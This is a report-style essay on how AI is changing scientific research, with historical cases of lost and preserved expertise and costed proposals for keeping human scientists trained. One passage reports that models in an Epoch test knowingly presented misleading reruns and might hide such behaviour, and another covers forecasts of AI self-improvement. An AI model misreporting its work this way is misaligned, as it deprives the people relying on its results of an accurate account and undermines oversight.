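The researchers whom Google DeepMind interviewed see validation, or testing ideas against reality, as the new bottleneck in science. AI makes hypotheses easy to produce, but testing them still means waiting for cells to grow and chemical reactions to finish. For example, the search that found the CRISPR-like system took less than a day, but as of early October nobody knew what the system did.

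Automated laboratories are still expensive and suit only some fields, though robots could eventually do more of the testing. Liu (2026), in a Chinese report on scientists' job prospects, writes that these laboratories remain poor at delicate tasks and at interpreting complex results. The jobs of technicians and early-career researchers who work at the bench are therefore relatively safe for now.

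But a job at the bench does not necessarily teach someone to direct research. A technician can run an experiment that AI designed and hand the data back for AI to interpret. Many scientists now also write "skills", short text files that tell an agent how to do a procedure, which give the agent some of the know-how that students once picked up in the laboratory. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at Google DeepMind, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing the experiments and analyses that their agents ran overnight. A student who started with such a job would lack the years of hands-on work that Latysheva can draw on when reviewing results.

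### Deciding what to act on

There is least evidence on how well AI decides which results deserve money or attention. The people who make these decisions are already struggling with the volume. Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol that submissions had surged since language models became popular and that reviewers were harder to find. He fears that low-quality papers could "strangle the system" and force journals into "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping". The Transmitter predicts that mass-produced science will be both better and more plentiful, but only if someone finds a way to pick out the reliable and important results.

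AI could probably do much of that sorting. Google DeepMind recommends that journals and funders begin by testing agents on objective tasks such as finding errors. Importance is harder to judge because it depends partly on what people want. AI may become better than any committee at predicting how many lives a research programme would save, but it cannot settle whether a country should pay for that programme or for a new telescope. People would still have to choose, though they need not be scientists. A minister choosing between two such plans would need a trustworthy explanation of each, which could come from a human expert or another AI system.

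### When people have to take over

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, deals mainly with industrial plants and argues that automation leaves operators to handle the most difficult situations with the least practice. Engineers automate whatever they can, and the operator watches the system and takes over when it fails. Manual skills and quick recall of the right knowledge both fade without use. An operator who has not been running the plant also needs time to work out its state.

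Watching the system does not solve this, because people cannot pay close attention for long to a display that rarely changes. And if engineers chose the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell when one of those decisions is wrong. Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned by running a plant by hand, which later generations would not have done. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

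Some senior scientists are in the same position as Bainbridge's first operators. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, the deputy director of Garraffo's group, learned to write code and supervise students before AI arrived. He told Sokol that this put him in a "sweet spot", able to benefit from AI without trusting it blindly. He also said that he could turn much of what he discusses with students into a prompt and get the results faster, but he was unsure that he wanted to.

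A chemical plant operator may have only minutes to respond to a failure, while a scientist who doubts a result can usually spend weeks relearning a method. Experts who are merely out of practice might therefore regain their skills in time, except in an emergency such as an epidemic. People who never learned the method would need much longer. Scientists may also get less warning, because a failing plant tends to set off an alarm, while a wrong scientific result may go unnoticed for years.

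### If AI becomes the better judge

The case for keeping experts to correct AI depends on their remaining able to do so. People who thought their work was safe from AI have often been wrong. Liu reports that early in 2026 the economist Anton Korinek expected AI to affect mathematicians by the following year, and that mathematicians disagreed. Within months, AI was solving open problems in their field. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score as well as on those with checkable answers. The best score in Epoch's trial rose by 17 points in about a month. By the time a student starting a PhD now has finished, AI may no longer make the mistakes they trained to catch.

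If AI becomes the better judge, human experts could do harm by overruling it. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Where AI was better than people, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Experts also reject true discoveries, as many did with Shechtman's crystals. Society could pay for a decade of training for people whose main effect was to delay good treatments. Bainbridge's argument supports this concern, since someone who judges less well than the machine cannot usefully supervise it.

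Society also might not need experts to tell it that AI had overtaken them. A funder could have scientists and AI each choose several hundred drugs, test them all as Peltz did with five, and compare how many succeeded. A good enough record would justify relying on AI for that kind of choice. Such a test would be much harder in fields where nobody learns for decades whether a question was worth asking.

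An AI system with a good record of choosing drugs might still report its results dishonestly. The models in Epoch's test could recognise that their reruns were misleading, but went ahead anyway. More capable systems might hide such behaviour better. A second AI system could check the first, but systems trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes. This is a good reason to keep some independent way of checking AI's work, but it does not show that the checkers have to be human, or that science needs as many of them as it has now.

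### How soon AI could do all of the research

AI companies' research is a useful early sign because agents can do most of it on computers. The evidence from the three leading companies is mixed. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't measure how much expertise the work required, since a contribution could be anything from a brief instruction to a long rewrite. But in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

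METR, which measures time horizons, found a clearer acceleration at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company's coding agents speed up research, but unevenly.

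Forecasts range from less than a year to about 14 years. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation, with about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

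These forecasts predict different things. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest Claude model "almost" a general intelligence, but counts only intellectual tasks done on a computer, which leaves out laboratory work and most actual jobs. Progress in judgment could also be slower than the headline figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because computers can check their answers.

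Even if the later forecasts are right, the need to correct AI is only a modest reason to train new scientists. A student who started a PhD in 2027 would probably not lead a laboratory until about 2037. If full automation arrived in 2040, the new leader would be needed for only three years, and a principal investigator who is 45 today would be only 59. The case for training new scientists is stronger if today's experts leave early or if automation takes much longer. Erdil's forecast gives an even chance that full automation arrives after 2040.

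### Reasons to keep experts even if AI is better

One reason to keep human experts is accountability. DeBardeleben argues that an institution must answer for its decisions, and this would still apply if AI made no mistakes. When a regulator approves a drug, someone has to be able to explain why, and to lose their job if the approval was reckless. That person needs to know enough to refuse to sign, but each institution needs only a few such people, and AI could help them.

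The Boston University essay warns that a handful of companies can degrade, reprice or withdraw the AI systems that scientists increasingly depend on. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that a company can also let outside experts in and then limit what they publish. To check results independently, scientists could compare answers from rival companies' systems, or run an open model on their own computers, without knowing much about the subject. But if the systems disagreed, or a company withdrew one, a country would need people in each important field who could work out what to do next.

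The broadest reason to keep human experts in research is the desire for human understanding, and astrophysicists disagree about how much it should count. In September 2025, a guest speaker at New York University ran an AI system called Denario in the background while he talked. It produced whole papers, some of them plausible, and he told an audience of mostly graduate students that the field no longer needed graduate students. Matthew Daunt, a seventh-year PhD student, was angry and thought even the best papers did not look very useful.

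David Hogg, an astrophysicist at the university, responded with a paper called "Why do we do astrophysics?" He argued that training graduate students is part of the purpose of the field, so they are not just a means of producing results. He thinks people enter the field because they enjoy the work itself, not just to find out the answers. Garraffo does want the answers, and she considers it "very narcissistic" to hold back the truth so that people can feel they discovered it. Yet she would also prefer AI to stop improving while people still have to ask the questions and make sense of the answers.

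Hogg's argument would hold however good AI became, but it depends on the public's willingness to pay for the experience of doing science. It is most persuasive in a field like astrophysics, which has only a few thousand researchers and few practical uses. A patient waiting for a drug has less reason to accept a slower search so that students can take part. Understanding also requires people who want to do the work that AI leaves them. More than half of the young mathematicians surveyed in autumn 2026 said they would rather quit the field than spend their careers digesting AI's proofs.

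## Past cases of expertise lost, rebuilt or deliberately kept

Governments have sometimes paid experts to stay in practice when there was too little work for them, and sometimes let them go and had to rebuild the skill later. The best-documented cases come from defence, where the state is the only customer and auditors publish the costs. Radiology, chess and Go are less clearly documented, but in all three, machines became able to do much of the experts' work.

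### Submarine designers with nothing to design

In the mid-2000s, the US Navy was finishing work on its Virginia-class submarines and, for the first time since the arrival of nuclear power, had no new class to design. It asked RAND, an American research organisation, whether its two submarine shipyards should keep designers they did not yet need or let them go and hire again later. RAND simulated both options for a new class whose design would start in 2014 and take 15 years and 35 million hours of work.

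| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping them through the gap | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total cost of the gap and the new design if they stay | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Cost of the new design if they go | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Delay if they go | about 3 years | about 7 years |

Electric Boat would spend $600 million keeping staff through the gap to save about $1 billion on the later design, and Newport News would spend $900 million to save about $3 billion. The retained staff would save money mainly by training newcomers. But keeping more than about 1,400 people would cost Electric Boat more than letting its staff go and starting again.

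These are forecasts, and the shipyards that stood to receive the money supplied much of the data. RAND assumed that each 1 percent of delay adds 1 percent to the cost. That fits two of the four past programmes it examined, but the Seawolf design took 107 percent longer than planned and cost 212 percent more. The model also assumes that a shipyard can always rebuild its workforce, however few designers remain, which probably makes letting people go look too cheap.

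Finding work for the retained designers was harder. Both shipyards believed that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their skill at designing new ones. In *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, a summary of the same research, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) suggest updating the current class or designing submarines that nobody will build, but doubt that even doing both would fully preserve the skill. They prefer starting the next class early and spreading its design over 20 years, which would give designers real work throughout and cut the total cost by a further 17 percent at Electric Boat and 22 percent at Newport News.

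Similarly, if AI does a laboratory's research, paying its scientists to stay will not keep their judgment sharp unless they also have research of their own to do.

### What happened when Britain let its designers go

Such a gap harmed Britain's submarine industry. When the government ordered the Astute class of attack submarines in 1997, almost 20 years had passed since engineers designed its predecessor, the Vanguard class. Employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard had kept some workers busy with surface ships, but according to RAND's later review of the programme, that work was very different from designing and building a nuclear submarine. Many suppliers had also left the industry.

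By August 2002, the submarine programme was more than three years late. The British government turned to Electric Boat for help. From 2003, about 100 of the company's experienced designers and managers helped produce the detailed drawings and taught the shipyard newer ways of building. By 2009, the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, above the original contract price, and the first submarine was 57 months late. It joined the Royal Navy in 2010. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that only five of the seven submarines had left the shipyard by February 2026.

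Lost skill was only part of the cause. The government had cut its team at the shipyard from about 50 people to four and handed responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine. It had also accepted an unrealistically low price, and it paid the contractor for installing pipes and cables before the drawings were finished, so workers later had to rip some out. Nobody has worked out how much of the overrun would have remained under better management. RAND concludes that a government need not avoid every gap, but should budget for rebuilding afterwards. In *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (2005), Schank, Riposo and colleagues had advised Britain to keep a core of designers whenever orders were low.

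Britain recovered the skill partly because an ally had kept it, but if AI displaced scientists everywhere at once, there might be no ally able to help.

### Can people forget how to make nuclear weapons?

In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented". Designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, so if they stopped practising and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft, even if it had the earlier designers' documents.

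Their account in The Independent describes how badly physicists underestimated this craft during the Second World War. Many thought the hard part would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that the Soviet Union and Britain each needed years to build their own atomic bombs, even though Soviet spies had obtained a description of the American plutonium bomb and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries also had to build plants to make the plutonium, so the delay is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it seems. They did succeed, which suggests that losing tacit knowledge makes a technology slow and expensive, but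 not impossible, to recover.

Some people would welcome the loss of nuclear weapons expertise. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament last.

The United States has tried to avoid losing its nuclear weapons expertise. Since its last nuclear test in 1992, its weapons laboratories have kept designers in practice with computer simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and the refurbishment of old warheads. Refurbishment alone cost about $2.1 billion between the 2003 and 2008 fiscal years. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to knowledge, including how it preserves old records and trains new weapons staff.

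The programme has kept a community of experts together for more than 30 years after nuclear testing, their main form of practice, ended. It is less clear how good their judgment is. Designers who have never seen one of their predictions fail in a nuclear test may be overconfident, and the most direct way to find out would be to resume testing.

### Fogbank, the material that had to be worked out again

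The same weapons programme also accidentally lost the skill of making Fogbank, a classified material used in some American warheads. Workers made it in the 1980s, and the government later closed and dismantled the plant. In 2000, the government decided that it needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

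The agency recognised the danger and planned to build the new plant two years early to leave time for relearning, practise in a small surviving pilot plant, and consider a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late. The agency stopped work at the pilot plant for a time after 2003 because it had moved the money to other programmes, and it put off developing a substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In March 2007, it found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead, due that September, was finished a year late.

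GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Solving the production problems took $22 million, developing a substitute took $23 million, and keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready took $24 million. The total was 1 to 3 percent of the agency's estimates for the whole refurbishment, which ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion.

The agency denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a reply republished in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any new plant for such a complex material would have had difficulties, but admitted that retirements had made them worse. However, TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a Los Alamos article from the same year that acknowledged almost all the institutional knowledge had been lost.

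That article traced the trouble to an impurity that the material turned out to need. The modern process removed it by cleaning one ingredient more thoroughly than the old process had. The original workers had not known the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down or told anyone. Better records might not have prevented the problem, but continuous production probably would have, because the workers would have seen the quality change as soon as they altered the process.

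By spring 2008, about eight years after the decision to restart, the agency was making Fogbank successfully. This is evidence that lost expertise can be recovered, but the scientists who solved the problem had trained in related fields and knew what the finished material should be like. People trying to recover a lost ability to choose good research questions would have no such specification.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

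In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept training them. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. According to The New York Times, the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, although it already used AI widely.

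AI did become good at part of a radiologist's job. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) found that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44 percent without missing more cancers. But radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images, and doctors were meanwhile ordering more scans. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and somebody has to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis.

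This was roughly what Fourie's model predicts for work that AI can only partly take over. But an ageing population also needed more scans, and a limited number of training places helped to push up pay, so AI does not account for the whole boom. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. Most of the evidence comes from years when each AI tool did one narrow task. Systems that can read many kinds of scan and draft the whole report could have a different effect.

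If American hospitals had followed the advice and admitted no radiology trainees from 2017 to 2021, the country would now have more than 5,000 fewer radiologists, a loss of roughly one in seven. It could not have replaced them quickly, because radiologists train for about five years after medical school. If the trainees had turned out not to be needed, training them would have wasted years of their lives and some public money, but they would have treated patients in the meantime.

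The prediction nevertheless put some people off. Gong and colleagues surveyed Canadian medical students for a 2019 study and found that about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because of AI. Radiology could do without those applicants because others wanted the places, and high pay kept attracting more. Mathematics departments cannot pay nearly as much.

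### Chess and Go after machines became better

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016. People kept playing chess. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in 2022, helped by the pandemic and a popular television series.

Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions had changed little for decades, then rose after AI overtook them, and they tried more new moves. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from a machine that is better than they are. But a Go program can evaluate every move within seconds, and scientists rarely get such quick feedback.

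The evidence on income and morale is less encouraging. The prize fund for the world chess championship was $3 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 2024, a fall of about two-thirds after inflation. Sponsorship and politics probably explain more of that fall than computers do, and leading players can now also earn money from online events and streaming. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that could not be defeated.

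Chess and Go are a weak guide to science because spectators pay to watch people compete, whereas the public pays for science mainly to get the results. In these games, a computer that plays better doesn't replace human players, and a player who secretly uses one is cheating.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose a move and may use computers, is a closer parallel. In the years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were skilled at directing their machines. As programs improved, this skill made less and less difference, and top correspondence games now nearly always end in a draw. Chess has fixed rules and a clear goal, though, so people may remain useful for longer in science.

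### Who paid, and how they knew what to keep

| Case | Who paid | What kept the skill alive | How anyone knew it would be needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American submarine design | The Navy | Designing new submarines; support work was not enough | Old submarines wear out on a known schedule |
| British submarine design | The government, and the contractor for part of the overrun | Little; surface ships were a poor substitute | The same schedule, but planners underestimated the cost of rebuilding |
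| Nuclear weapons design | The US government | Simulations, experiments and refurbishment | The government plans to keep its weapons indefinitely |
| Fogbank | The US government | Nothing after the plant closed | It did not know until 2000 |
| Radiology | Patients, insurers and taxpayers | Treating patients | Nobody had to predict it, because demand never fell |
| Chess and Go | Players, sponsors and spectators | Competition | There was no practical need |

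In the defence cases, the organisation that paid to keep the skill was also the one that would suffer without it. Research funding is more scattered. If one university paid the full cost of keeping a group of human experimenters, every other university could call on them in an emergency, so each would prefer that another paid.

The small grants to Soviet scientists showed that keeping people can be inexpensive if they already have work they want to do. It costs much more when somebody also has to create the work. RAND's figures imply a cost of about $200,000 a year, in 2006 dollars, for each extra submarine designer. Bainbridge warned that operators who rarely have to intervene need the most training, which suggests that the cost would rise as AI became more reliable.

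Planners also knew what they were preserving. The Navy could list the skills a submarine requires and estimate when it would next need them. A science funder does not know which field will produce the next result that AI misjudges, so it would have to keep some experts in many fields, most of whom might never be needed. Fogbank is the case most like this, because nobody closing the plant expected to want the material again.

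These cases probably exaggerate how often lost expertise causes trouble. Auditors investigated Fogbank because a warhead was late. If the government had never needed the material again, no one would have had a reason to investigate the same loss of records and staff. People who describe a loss may also have something to gain from it. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nukewatch, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, points out that supporters of new warheads used the Fogbank trouble to argue for building them, and that restoring production mainly required the agency to make it a priority.

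People rarely write about skills that disappear harmlessly. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, and this became news mainly because the academy brought the subject back in 2015, when officers worried that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. Restoring it was easy because the method was in textbooks and other sailors still used it. To estimate how often lost skills are needed again, researchers could list every specialism in a group of laboratories in, say, 1980, and count how many of those that died out were later needed.

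## Proposals for preserving scientific expertise, and what they would cost

Nobody has made such a count, so anyone planning to preserve expertise has to do it without knowing which skills scientists will need again. Mathematicians wrote most of the detailed plans, nearly all of them between June and November 2026, while AI was solving one open problem after another in their field. Few of the plans include a cost estimate.

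### Keeping people in research

*The Human Guarantee*, an open letter from early-career geoscientists (Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), asks for stable funding that protects research and training from repeated interruptions. Bridge grants, which pay salaries while a laboratory waits for its next grant, would be the most direct way to provide it.

Suppose a junior researcher costs $80,000 a year to employ and a grant arrives three months late. Bridge grants to cover 100 such people for those three months would cost $2 million. The study of late NIH grants found that a delay left about six more junior researchers in every 100 without US earnings, so if bridge grants prevented all of those departures, they would cost about $330,000 per person kept. They would cost far less if the funder treated the money as an advance and recovered it when the delayed grant arrived. But bridge grants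 would not help where a laboratory had its money but chose to spend it on AI.

Fellowships deal with that problem better because a principal investigator can't spend them on computing. Moving a tenth of US postdocs from research grants to fellowships, at $80,000 per person per year, would redirect about $530 million a year. The money need not be new, but laboratories would then have less to spend on producing the results they had promised. Extending a fellowship from three years to five would add $160,000 per person. If there was still no job at the end, the extra years might only delay the person's departure, as the small grants seem to have done for the youngest Soviet scientists.

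Permanent posts funded by endowments are safer than others. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) points out that donors gave endowments specifically for academic mathematics, and that universities generally cannot spend this money on anything else. *Math after AI* describes a more radical proposal from the mathematician Max Weinreich, who wants departments to reserve some posts for people who avoid AI. This would keep a few mathematicians in practice, but departments would struggle to check who was avoiding it.

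Zaccagnino and colleagues also want careers to depend less on how many papers and citations a researcher has. Counting papers made some sense when each one took months of work. One young mathematician now fears that employers will expect dozens of papers, "cranked out by people that don't fully understand them". Dropping the count would cost almost nothing, but committees would need another way to choose between candidates.

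### Making sure that students still learn

Keeping people in jobs preserves expertise only if they learn something there. A respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues' survey wants professors to keep giving students good small projects that ChatGPT could do. The respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed, and that student became their mentor for the rest of the PhD. Reserving such projects mainly takes time, since the result arrives later and somebody has to supervise.

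Reserved projects are hard to protect from other people's use of AI. Another respondent's group had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI. A visiting student heard them present it and afterwards privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof.

Training could instead alternate between work with and without AI. *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a conversation between two mathematicians, discusses this division. Kontorovich compares using AI for course exercises to driving a forklift into a gym to lift the weights. Aviation has a similar practice, and the OECD's *AI and scientific productivity* cites the argument that pilots should regularly fly by hand so they can cope if the autopilot fails.

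The experiments on learning support having scientists do some work without AI for practice, but nobody knows how much they need. Kontorovich thought students could easily tell when they were handing over too much to AI. Koberda replied that recognising this may take training, and Kontorovich agreed. So supervisors would probably have to set the limits at first.

Reproducing known results is another way to practise, and it delays nobody because the answers already exist. In seismology, for example, software detects when earthquake waves arrive. Zaccagnino and colleagues recommend checking its detections against the original recordings, including stretches where it found nothing. A student who did this would learn how the software fails and quickly find out whether each judgment was right.

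But a PhD made up mostly of reproducing known results would have the same fault as school laboratory classes. *The Research Guide* (Samsonau and Pearce, 2026) criticises those classes because the teacher fixes the question, method and expected result in advance, which leaves out the judgment that defines research.

pracheeac, in *Free the PhD*, an essay by a former life-sciences academic, would use AI to free time for that judgment. Biology students spend much of their first two years reading their way to the edge of what is known. The essay argues that AI could cut this to weeks, and that students could then repeatedly practise choosing which problems matter most, something they now do only a handful of times in a whole PhD. This would train a part of steering that most programmes neglect. But a reader who was new to research replied that language models sometimes invent papers and findings,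 and worried about being led astray. Students would also rarely learn whether they had chosen well.

Universities need to know whether students have learned anything, and a polished thesis no longer shows that. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how an oral examination can test this. After a student states a definition, the examiner asks what would go wrong without one of its conditions. After a theorem, the examiner asks for an example that only just satisfies it. The examiner can also give the student an unfamiliar short proof and ask why a particular phrase is there. Students may use AI to prepare but not during the examination.

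If a department with 100 PhD students gave each one a two-hour oral examination every year with three examiners, it would need 600 hours of staff time, or about 15 working weeks for one person. A department could spare that much time. The examination works best in subjects where a person can show understanding by talking. It would be less good at testing whether a biologist can tell a discovery from a contaminated sample.

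### Hiring and credit

Students will work towards whatever gets them a job. Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, want mathematics to give up its "ownership culture", in which status depends on who proved what first. They propose that universities judge candidates through talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and joint work, and stop basing the decision on papers alone. A deep piece of mathematics takes three to five years to absorb, but Kontorovich estimates that three to five minutes of a job talk are enough to notice that a candidate is only pretending to have absorbed it.

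A department with 300 applicants can't hold long discussions with all of them, so it would still need papers or letters to decide whom to invite. Discussion also favours people who are confident and speak the language well. Koberda fears that a few senior figures would become judges of a vague quality called "taste". He suggests transparent standards and several evaluators, but admits he has no good solution. Kontorovich expects departments that hire for charm to fall behind those that hire for knowledge, although by then the better candidates may have left mathematics.

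The most practical proposals come from 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that committees give credit for clear explanations, new questions, shared software and rewriting AI systems' verified proofs so that people can read them. It also suggests that departments consider letting applicants omit research plans, presumably because AI might carry them out first. The report says these changes may temporarily give faculty more work.

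Junior researchers have asked people with authority to make decisions. Before their wider survey, Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed MIT's mathematics graduate students and discussed the results in an open letter to their department. Respondents to the wider survey complained that prominent mathematicians offered personal opinions while departments, journals and funders had said little officially. One wrote that uncertainty about how employers would judge candidates was the biggest source of stress. A department could relieve some of that uncertainty at almost no cost by publishing its hiring criteria.

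Statements of principle cost little too, but nobody has to follow them. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) has more than 2,600 signatories, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It says that human authors must take responsibility for results, and warns that AI may do the most harm to students and early-career mathematicians. Its working group finished the text in May, before the summer's run of AI proofs.

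OpenAI approached several leading researchers about joining an external board, but they instead set up an independent group of nine, the advisory group on mathematics and AI (AGMAI). It takes no payment and has no power over any company. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The paper first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, then explains how to publish any results responsibly.

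A week later OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) accused the company of ignoring AGMAI's central request. OpenAI did provide some of the information the group wanted, including how many problems the model had attempted. AGMAI may therefore have influenced how OpenAI published its results, but it did not stop the company from producing them.

### New jobs checking and explaining AI's results

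AI may create some of the jobs needed to keep experts in practice. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) argues that the effort needed to produce proofs is falling faster than the effort needed for two other tasks someone has to do: deciding whether a formal statement means what people intended, and understanding what the proof has shown and why it matters.

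AGMAI proposes that AI companies help pay for this. A company that publishes results nobody understands would fund efforts to understand them, and pay more for more important and complex results. Existing non-profit organisations would choose the recipients, so that companies could not decide which mathematics people study.

OpenAI's October release contained 372 families of results. If understanding and explaining each family took one mathematician a year, at $150,000 a year, the work would cost about $56 million. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but it would support only 372 people for one year. These jobs would become careers only if the companies kept publishing difficult results and paying people to explain them. Many young mathematicians would not want such jobs, and AI may learn to explain its proofs better than people can.

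Outside mathematics, Zaccagnino and colleagues want universities to set aside working time for peer review and to reward it in promotions. This matters because the tasks that automation creates tend to go to junior staff and do little for their careers. The OECD essay cites cleaning data and supervising laboratory robots as examples, and warns that junior staff also take much of the blame when the equipment fails. An "AI auditor" with no route to promotion could be in the same position.

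Samsonau and Pearce propose a profession of "research guides" to teach research to school pupils, undergraduates and adults outside PhD programmes. They model it on the research software engineer, a job title that a small group invented in 2012. The first workshop for these engineers attracted 56 people in 2013, and by 2024 their American association had thousands of members. The new profession could give scientists work that uses their judgment and attract more young people to science. But research software engineers had employers who needed their code, and it is less clear who would pay research guides.

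### Access to AI

Scientists need to be able to afford AI systems to learn how to check them. Among the 181 young mathematicians who told Brandenberger and colleagues how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62 percent paid at least partly with their own money, and only 23 percent had access through a department or university. One feared a "class struggle" between those who could afford the most powerful models and those who could not.

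Giving every US postdoc $2,000 of AI use a year would cost about $130 million. That would remove some of the inequality, but universities would still depend on a few companies. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes two alternatives from September. A foundation associated with the mathematician Terence Tao proposed open models that the mathematical community would govern. The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos suggested a publicly funded "CERN for AI-assisted science", after the European physics laboratory. The Leiden Declaration similarly calls for public computing and for research laboratories independent of industry. A public project could easily fall behind the companies' best models, and scientists would then keep paying for those.

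Wider access to AI tools could also mean that researchers learn less. *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum) cites a 2025 survey in which 58 percent of researchers used AI tools at work but only 27 percent thought they had adequate training. It recommends "speed bumps", meaning time to discuss how a field should use AI before everyone adopts it, and more money for studying AI's effects on research.

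### A postdoc or $2,000 of AI

One young mathematician feared a choice between spending $2,000 on AI use and $40,000 a year on a postdoc. That choice is plausible, since AI has solved long-open problems for a few thousand dollars, according to *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026).

In practice the postdoc would use AI too, so the university is choosing between spending $2,000 on the AI system alone and $42,000 on the AI system and a postdoc. Suppose the professor and the AI system would produce research worth $60,000 a year, and adding a postdoc would raise that to $70,000. If only the value of the research counts, the university should buy just the AI system, because the postdoc costs $40,000 and adds $10,000.

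This comparison leaves out training. The university pays for a year of research either way, but hiring the postdoc also produces a more experienced scientist. The OECD essay calls this training a key public good that justifies public spending on research, and notes that Britain set up a government research department in 1916 partly to increase its supply of skilled researchers. In the example, the postdoc is worth hiring if a year of training is worth more than $30,000 to society.

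If the position lasts four years and only the 17 in every 100 postdocs who ever get a tenure-track job use the training, it would have to make each of those 17 worth about $700,000 more to society to meet this test. The required figure is much lower if postdocs who go into industry or government also use what they learned, as many do.

The university gets little of this benefit, because most postdocs take their skills elsewhere. Choosing the AI could therefore be right for the university but wrong for the country. A public funder could cover the missing $30,000, preferably through a fellowship.

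Three things could change the answer:

- **The professor's time.** Someone has to direct the AI system and check its work. If that took 200 hours a year at $100 an hour, the $2,000 option would really cost $22,000.
- **What the postdoc does.** A postdoc who passes every problem to the AI system gets little training, and the university pays $42,000 for roughly what it could have had for $2,000.
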